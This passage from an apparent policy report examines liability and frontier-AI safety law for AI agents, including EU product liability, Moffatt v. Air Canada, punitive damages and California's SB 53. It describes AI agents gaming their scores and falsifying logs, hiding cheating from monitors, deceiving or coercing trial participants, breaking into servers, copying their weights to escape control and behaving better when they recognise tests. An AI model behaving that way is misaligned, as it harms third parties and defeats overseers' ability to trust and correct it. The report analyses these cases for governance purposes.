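### Damage that counts under EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Some older summaries give the wrong date because the EU corrected it by a day in May. A company that sold an agent on or before that date could still fall under the new rules if a later update substantially changes the agent,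 because the Directive treats such a change as a new release.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Information doesn't count as a product, so the Directive covers an agent that deletes a file more clearly than one that gives bad advice.

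Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The company with the empty mailbox therefore has no claim under the Directive, whatever caused the deletion. If an agent overheats and ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses both for work and at home, the manufacturer may have to pay for the laptop, but not for a client list stored on it, because the Directive excludes data used for work even if it also has some private use. The European Union says the stricter rule for data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits.

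Data that the owner can recover for free doesn't automatically count as a loss. After Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, a claim under these rules would have failed because the data was used for business and the rollback restored it.

Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the Directive, though victims may have claims under other laws. The Directive therefore leaves out much of the harm an office agent is likely to do, such as paying the wrong supplier or forwarding confidential letters. It seems likely to matter most for agents that control physical equipment, affect people's health or manage private files.

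### A misaligned act can be a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, not what a particular customer hoped for. Courts consider the product's design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A manufacturer can't avoid liability for an unsafe product by warning of every conceivable failure.

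A court can apply all of these factors without knowing what an agent was trying to do. The Directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This description fits an agent that has learned to game its score. A claimant would have to show that the agent was less safe than people could expect, but not that it had a goal of its own.

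Suppose a family rather than a company had used the mailbox agent, and the lost messages included years of photographs. The four histories might then turn out as follows.

| Why the family's mailbox is empty | Is a defect likely? | What the manufacturer might argue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a request | Yes, if people can expect it to check before deleting everything | The request really was ambiguous |
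| An angry relative with access ordered the deletion | Probably not | The agent did what an authorised user asked |
| A hidden instruction redirected the agent | Yes, if its security was worse than people can expect | No available defence stops every such attack |
| The agent gamed its score | Yes | Nobody could have discovered the tendency |

The relative's order is the clearest case of misuse and supports the weakest claim. That claim could still succeed, because foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse and a court might think that an agent should delay any deletion of a whole mailbox. In the hijacking case, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the family because the stranger also caused the damage, but it could try to recover the money from the stranger if they can be found.

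The last argument in the table is a real defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance doesn't excuse it. But since some models behave differently in tests, a manufacturer could argue that no existing test would have exposed its agent's tendency to delete messages. The difference between misalignment and pure malfunction could matter most in court here, because testing is more likely to reveal an ordinary error.

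The defence should get harder to use now that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are public. A manufacturer also keeps control of a product for as long as it can update it, and during that time it can't rely on the limits of what was known when the product was sold.

A company also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer could probably use this defence if an agent escaped from its private tests and damaged somebody's home computer. The victim would then need a different kind of claim, such as negligence (failing to take reasonable care).

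### Proving it without opening the model

Claimants normally have to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Most people couldn't do this if it meant explaining what happened inside a language model, so the Directive makes it easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

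The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use caused the damage. The EU's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes every photograph when a user asks it to sort them by date seems nearly as clear a case. The phrase is harder to apply to an agent that drifts from its task over several weeks, or to one that achieves the goal it is given by harmful means.

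Another presumption applies when complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect is likely, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or why they make proof difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

If the law requires a product to log its operation and the product can't do so, the court presumes that it is defective. This gives manufacturers of high-risk systems a financial reason to follow the AI Act's logging rule once it applies. A claimant might also argue that an agent is defective if it can falsify its log.

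Several companies may be liable for the same damage. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's model, and a defect in the model makes the agent unsafe, the family can claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer has a defence if the fault lay in the start-up's design or in its instructions to the developer. The two companies might argue over whether the fault lies in the start-up's poor choice of score or in how readily the model games scores, but the family doesn't have to settle that argument before it gets paid.

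### What is left for a business

A business that loses data has to seek compensation elsewhere, usually first under its contract with the supplier. Contracts often limit what a supplier must pay, and the Directive's ban on such limits protects only people who can claim under it. The business could also sue for negligence under national law, but it would have to prove that somebody was careless.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made such claims easier by helping people and companies obtain evidence about AI systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Law360, which expects the Product Liability Directive to remain the main standard for AI products for the foreseeable future. The remaining rules give the most help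 to people with private losses, though businesses may well be the heaviest users of agents.

In the United States, negligence claims often fail when the only loss is financial. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that courts should relax this limit when a model causes economic or emotional harm through conduct that resembles serious wrongdoing by a person. An agent that defrauded a shop would then expose its developer to a claim, while an agent that gave the shop mediocre pricing advice would not. Courts would consider how closely the agent's conduct resembled human wrongdoing, but not whether the agent wanted anything.

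### When an agent misleads a customer

Consumers can more easily hold a business liable when its AI tells them something false. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for them within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, as another page on the website explained.

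Moffatt sued for the difference in price. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether a false statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

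The tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had been careless, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and this caused a loss. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 (Canadian) in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it did not ask why the chatbot had got the policy wrong. The chatbot might have invented the rule or learned it from an old web page. The result would presumably have been the same if training had led it to deceive customers because deception earned higher satisfaction scores.

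The reasoning in *Moffatt* applies just as well to an agent that promises refunds the company never approved, although the chatbot in that case only answered questions and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. Contract law may also bind the company to such a promise. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. In their view, people who let an AI make contracts for them can't object later that they didn't know what it was doing.

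This rule can also work against consumers. If a shopper's own agent buys something after being told only to compare prices, the seller may have done nothing wrong, and the shopper may have to rely on a right to return goods or a claim against the agent's supplier.

Public authorities can act without waiting for a customer to sue. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important, even if the company didn't intend to. In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI as a replacement for human sales staff, alleging that it had misled small businesses about earnings and refunds. The case concerned the company's claims about its product, not an agent's actions. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans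 misleading practices towards consumers, and the competition authority can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

Consumer protection laws are useful when a business's agent deceives thousands of customers out of small sums, since few of them would bother to sue. They do little for outsiders with no commercial relationship to the business, such as a company whose servers an escaped agent has broken into.

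### The defence that the AI acted alone

California has since barred the argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law is mainly a precaution. When the bill was before the state senate, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which a defendant had won with this defence. It cited Air Canada as having tried it, and quoted a news article that attributed the words "separate legal entity" to the airline. Those words were the tribunal's paraphrase, so even this example is weaker than the analysis suggests.

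Technology and business groups opposed the bill because they feared it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

AB 316 therefore changes less for agents than it may seem to. If an agent gamed its score and emptied a mailbox, the developer could not argue in its defence that the agent decided to do this on its own. But it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, which may be much the same argument in practice. A company whose agent was hijacked could still blame the hijacker. Claimants would also still have to prove every part of their case, and one of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, accepted that the bill would not make this any easier.

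### Judging conduct without intentions

Some legal rules depend on a state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If an AI has no states of mind, a company could avoid liability under such rules by having an AI do things that would make the company liable if an employee did them.

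Ayres and Balkin argue that because current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, courts should judge AI by objective standards, which assess conduct regardless of what the actor was thinking. They see an AI program as a technology that some people use and that affects others, so they place responsibility on the people and companies behind it. They compare these people and companies to an employer or other "principal" who is responsible for someone acting on their behalf.

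They propose two methods, both from existing law. The first is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts already treat people who were substantially certain that an act would cause harm as though they had intended the harm. The second is to hold conduct to the standard of a reasonable person. Those who design or use an AI would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

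If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing, filtering and warning users, not whether the chatbot acted with malice. Designers would also have to plan for users who try to produce defamatory material. Where the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for financial advisers and others who must put a client's interests first, a company using an AI for the work would have to meet that standard.

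One objection is that this makes companies liable more easily for AI than for people. Ayres and Balkin reply that liability depends on a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human freedom. People who feared liability for every honest mistake might say less, and public debate would suffer. They argue that an AI has no such freedom to protect and can't be deterred from speaking. This reply is strong for the AI itself, but the developer can be deterred, and could make its model refuse to discuss public figures at all. Ayres and Balkin accept that listeners have an interest in receiving information, but don't think it justifies a weaker standard.

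Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that courts should treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, using a list of factors, without granting AI systems legal personhood. They rely on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies that nobody had given them.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to AI where necessary. They differ in the evidence a court would need. A court can apply a presumption about foreseeable consequences using the record of a single incident, whereas showing that an agent persists with a goal probably requires repeated tests. The presumption is simpler and seems better for compensation, because a victim's loss is the same whether or not the agent had a goal. Gervais and Nay's approach may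 be more useful where the law reserves a heavier penalty for deliberate wrongdoing.

Neither approach fully deals with harm that nobody foresaw. Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioural malfunction" rule for negligence to address this. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the jury could infer from this alone that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it was not. If an agent broke into a stranger's servers, the victim wouldn't have to identify the precaution the developer had missed, but would still have to know whose agent it was.

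Existing lawsuits suggest that claimants would still look for evidence of carelessness, partly because it can increase damages. Ramakrishnan points to the lawsuit brought by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. That allegation concerns people's decisions, even though the immediate cause the family alleges is a model's behaviour.

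### Where claims run out

Like the EU's definition of a serious incident, liability law normally requires actual harm, so people usually can't sue over a dangerous act stopped in time. The prospect of paying damages can still make a company careful in advance. It works best for harms that the company expects, that can be traced to it and that it could afford to pay for.

Harm becomes difficult to trace when several agents are involved. For example, a shop's purchasing agent asks a supplier's sales agent for a quote, a third company's agent checks the price and a fourth makes the payment. The shop ends up with 10,000 umbrellas it didn't need. Each agent may have acted reasonably on the messages it received, so there may be no single defect or careless company to blame. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) finds that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across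 developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and calls for infrastructure to identify agents and trace their actions.

The Product Liability Directive helps a little in such cases, since courts can consider how products foreseeably affect one another and hold several manufacturers liable together. But the shop can't claim under it, because the shop isn't a natural person and its loss is purely financial.

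Even a successful claimant needs a defendant who can pay. Insurance often covers damages that a small company can't pay itself, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from general business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. An exclusion doesn't change who is liable, but it can leave someone harmed by a start-up's agent with a judgment that the company can't pay.

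The Directive allows but doesn't require EU countries to compensate victims through special schemes when the liable company is insolvent. An ordinary scheme would also be too small for a catastrophe.

### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release an agent that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Multiplying the harm by its probability gives an expected cost of $100 million, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk.

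The developer's expected liability is much smaller than the expected harm. It can't pay more than the $50 billion it owns, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of paying that much gives an expected liability of $0.5 million. The remaining $99.5 million of expected harm falls on other people. A developer that cared only about money would therefore refuse to spend $1 million on a precaution that would save the public an expected $100 million.

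Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. An article in Noema points out that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care about additional harm. If the agent in the example could cause $100 trillion in damage instead of $10 trillion, the developer's expected liability would still be $0.5 million.

The problem would be the same whether misalignment, a criminal's use of the agent or a simple error caused the disaster. But misaligned and highly capable agents are among the few products for which people seriously discuss losses of this size.

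### Weil's remedy

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a danger of catastrophe. Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation, usually as a punishment and a deterrent. Here, they would charge the developer for a catastrophe that might have happened, without waiting for one to occur.

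Suppose the flaw in the invented example, which could cause a $10 trillion disaster, also has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident. If the accident happens, the developer pays $10 million in compensation as usual. Because there is only a 10% chance of a case, a court that wanted to recover the missing $99.5 million on average would have to divide it by 10% and award $995 million in punitive damages, about 100 times the victims' loss. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay for the full risk, and would have a reason to spend money on reducing it.

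In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for a claimant's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that the defendant could never pay for, $99.5 million in the example. CP is the claimant's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm that the defendant could pay for. With one claimant, CP is $10 million and CT is 10% of that, or $1 million, so the first two terms give $995 million.

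The last term reflects how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. EP measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this claimant's kind of injury, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries the developer could compensate. If halving the chance of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, EP is 1, but if it cuts the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. With an EP of 0.2 and an EA of 1, the award would fall to $199 million. Weil includes this term so that developers can't escape punitive damages by preventing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

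Weil's main illustration is a case of misalignment. A company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers, including another AI that is monitoring it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. That amount would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million.

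These figures omit the probability of the accident. A $2 billion award after the accident covers the whole expected cost only if the accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the award should have been $20 billion. Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm a system has actually done, which would produce the same shortfall. A jury would have to estimate the chances of both the small accident and the catastrophe, and an error in either could change the award enormously.

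The participants would also receive 200 times their losses. The payment is meant to influence the developer, not to give the participants what they deserve, so a legislature could reasonably send some of the money elsewhere.

### What US law allows

Weil accepts that existing law is an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against a developer that believed its agent was safe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that no precedent exists for calculating punitive damages from risks that never materialised, and concludes that legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

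Even if a legislature removed the requirement of malice, punitive damages would still be subject to the limits that the US Supreme Court has drawn from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. In the invented example, a ratio of nine to one would limit punitive damages to $90 million. With a 10% chance of the accident, the developer would expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages, less than a tenth of the missing $99.5 million.

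The ratio isn't absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the court upheld punitive damages 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. That reasoning seems to help Weil only where the potential harm is to the claimant. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that this was the potential harm it had considered earlier, and held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so Weil's larger awards would be vulnerable on appeal even if a statute authorized them. A fine or a fee paid to the government might be easier to defend.

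### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster from a 1 in a million chance, though the difference would change the award tenfold. Weil suggests breaking the problem into pathways. For each one, evaluators would estimate whether the system could cause a catastrophe that way and, if so, how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the risks from each pathway would give a minimum estimate, since evaluators may have missed some.

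Weil also replies that regulators would need similar estimates, at least implicitly, and would have to make them earlier, while a jury would know how the system had failed. This advantage is limited, because Weil wants the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have at the time of training or deployment. Evaluators can use the accident to decide what to examine, but they aren't supposed to raise their estimate because it happened.

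The remedy also needs small accidents to be reasonably common, and Weil concedes that it works poorly if a dangerous system gives few such warnings. In the invented example, if the $10 million accident had a 0.1% chance instead of 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $99.5 billion. That is about twice what the developer is worth, and so more than it could pay. The same happens if the accident keeps its 10% chance but the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 in 1,000. Punitive damages therefore work best for moderate risks with frequent warnings, and worst for an agent that behaves well until it can do great harm.

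Weil would cover part of this gap with compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't get insurance or raise enough capital from investors couldn't deploy the model. Developers would therefore pay for the risk before any accident. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no catastrophes of this kind. The recent exclusions suggest that insurers are reluctant to cover risks they can't price this way.

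Weil was responding to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which argues that liability should mostly fill gaps until there is proper regulation. According to Weil, the paper suggests US nuclear accident law as a possible model. That law requires operators to buy insurance but doesn't make them pay for losses above a cap. Weil objects that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers should carry the risk of the worst outcomes themselves.

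Another dispute is over strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Weil favours it because some harmful behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, so a court couldn't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial risk of such behaviour can itself be careless. Strict liability for misuse would also push developers to block useful abilities. A developer might make its model refuse to write harmless code that one user in a million could turn into a weapon, because the developer would pay for the harm but receive little of the benefit.

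Ramakrishnan also argues that a negligence rule gives developers better incentives when a disaster would bankrupt them, because good precautions might save them from liability altogether. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected liability |
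|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, because its total expected cost is $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme and $205 million for the comprehensive one. Under negligence, if courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that programme, pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster.

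But if courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability here only when reasonable care costs less than the liability it removes. Neither rule leads a purely self-interested developer to adopt the programme that society needs.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A cautious lawyer might have advised Anthropic against searching its old transcripts for more break-ins, since each discovery could become evidence in a lawsuit. Large punitive damages would make that advice more tempting to follow. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover what their models might do. He concludes that the government or independent experts need the power to check before anyone is harmed.

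## Laws for frontier developers that apply before harm occurs

People receive compensation only after something has gone wrong, and the prospect of paying it does little to discourage a company from taking a risk that could bankrupt it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, before a model has harmed anyone. These developers must plan for severe risks, publish their plans and report certain incidents to the state. The EU's Code of Practice contains much the same commitments, but signing it is voluntary.

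The state laws don't replace lawsuits for compensation. IRMI, an insurance publisher, notes that New York's law creates no private right of action, so a company whose servers an agent broke into couldn't sue under it. The company might still use the developer's published plan in an ordinary negligence claim, because a developer that ignored its own precautions would struggle to show it had taken reasonable care.

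### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 adopts key ideas from Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of academics wrote for the state. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the working group divided risks into malicious use, failure and systemic effects, much like the International AI Safety Report. Failure included hallucinations, reward hacking and models that pursue unintended goals. The legislature built SB 53 around the size of the possible harm and a short list of ways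 a model might contribute to it, rather than around these categories.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. Most of the planning duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The start-up that built the mailbox agent on someone else's model has no duties under the law.

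The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* carries in its collection of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of these results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of property

The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its conduct must amount to a cyberattack, or be something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

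Help with a weapon is clearly misuse, and evading control is usually a sign of misalignment. The list of crimes is harder to apply because most of the crimes depend on intent. A worker at a chemical plant who misread a sensor and released a gas that killed 60 people wouldn't have committed murder. The usual charge would be involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on the list. An agent that made the same error, a pure malfunction, could therefore kill more than 50 people without the event fitting California's definition of a catastrophic risk, although industrial safety law would presumably apply.

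The words "single incident" exclude some harm too. If an agent stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the victims would lose $2 billion, but a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Each framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The law therefore clearly covers models that are not yet available outside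 the company, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does.

### The four incidents that developers must report

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds, which can be sorted roughly by cause.

| Incident | Harm required | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | Misuse, unless the model did it |
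| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Harm resulting from that risk | Misuse or misalignment |
| People lose control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Any |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | Misalignment |

SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could use the International AI Safety Report's strict definition or a much looser one. The law's requirement of death or injury matters more than the missing definition. If an agent copied its weights to servers around the world and nobody could find or stop all the copies, that would be loss of control by even the strictest definition. But if the copies had not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the event as loss of control or as theft of weights. A company that had signed the Code of Practice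 would have 5 days to report it under the Code.

Deception of the developer is the only incident that can count before any harm occurs. It counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The exception for evaluations is sensible. Researchers often set up situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and a developer that had to report every resulting deception might run fewer of these tests. The exception is also fairly narrow. If a model hides its abilities during an ordinary test of its biology knowledge, the incident could still count as reportable because the test wasn't designed to produce deception.

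The condition about catastrophic risk is more troublesome because the developer is the first to judge whether it has been met. A model that deletes one line from a monitoring log has done no damage, so its developer may treat the deletion as a curiosity, even if an outsider would consider it a warning.

The deception must also target the developer. The mailbox agent that gamed its score and wrote a false log deceived the company using it, so its behaviour wouldn't qualify even if it ran on a frontier model. This is a large omission because most agents work for customers.

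The wording "to subvert" also suggests a purpose. An agent may write a false log because it has learned to avoid scrutiny, or because it has made up an entry, as language models sometimes do. A developer may not know which before the reporting deadline. Judging the deception by its effect on oversight, as the International AI Safety Report does, would be safer than waiting for proof of motive.

The incidents of 2026 show how narrow the list of critical safety incidents is. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in cybersecurity exercises. This could count if the exercises were not designed to provoke deception and the attempt showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Claude's break-in at a real company is less likely to count, because nobody died or was injured and the model wrote openly in its reasoning that the target was real.

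### Deadlines, secrecy and enforcement

A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, while fines for breaching the EU's rules on models can reach 3% of worldwide revenue.

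Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The exemption has a good reason, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help somebody repeat it, but it also prevents outsiders from looking up which companies have reported incidents or what happened. Starting in 2027, the Office must publish information about the incidents every year, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't connect an incident with a company. A lawsuit by the state's attorney general, who alone can seek the penalties, would be more visible.

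Secrecy matters less if officials can check what companies tell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law gives them no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

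*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence: companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while government bodies check their claims. But it also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The two organisations disagree mainly about how much the law can achieve despite its weaknesses.

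The demand for more information seems right to me as a matter of design, and the definitions are the obvious place to start.

A law meant to collect evidence about loss of control will collect very little if it requires developers to report incidents only after someone is injured.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

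The amendments narrowed what developers must report. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, the original definition of a safety incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That wording resembles the definition of a control incident in the voluntary US guidance of October 2026, and it would fit Claude's break-in much better than California's list does. New York replaced it with definitions close to California's, so both states now have the same gaps.

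New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, also describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make detailed rules. A shorter deadline helps if other companies need to protect themselves from the same agent, but a report written within three days will often include little about the cause.

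MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions left out of the final version. Both would have helped the state find incidents that a developer had missed or chosen not to report. New York, like California, lets members of the public report incidents, but few people outside a developer could know that a model had deceived the developer.

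Illinois has also enacted a frontier law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

### Tests that a model can recognise

All these laws rely heavily on what developers learn from testing. Tests work well for ordinary accidents. If an agent completes 3,000 varied tasks without deleting the wrong file, its developer can be about 95% confident that it would delete one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar tasks. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which is usually a safe assumption for a pure malfunction, since an agent that misreads dates will misread them in both settings.

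A perfect score on 3,000 tasks can't be safely used to estimate how often a misaligned agent would misbehave at work if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose it recognised 2,700 of the tasks as tests and behaved well on them for that reason. Only the other 300 would be good evidence of how it behaves at work, and they support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on its rate of misbehaviour, ten times weaker than the limit from all 3,000. If it recognised every task, the score would be almost no evidence of its conduct elsewhere.

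Volkswagen deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI agent could learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

Current models can often recognise tests, as the International AI Safety Report and the cyber agencies of five countries warned in 2026. Models can also mistake the real world for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package. A model that takes risks only in simulations will take them in the real world whenever it makes this mistake.

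A developer can therefore comply with SB 53, publish honest test results and still give the state a misleading picture. Evidence from sources other than tests can partly correct this. The summaries of internal use could include how a model behaved during months of ordinary work, and a whistleblower might know about behaviour that no test produced. Incident reports would help most, if the definitions covered more incidents.

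### Proposals in Congress

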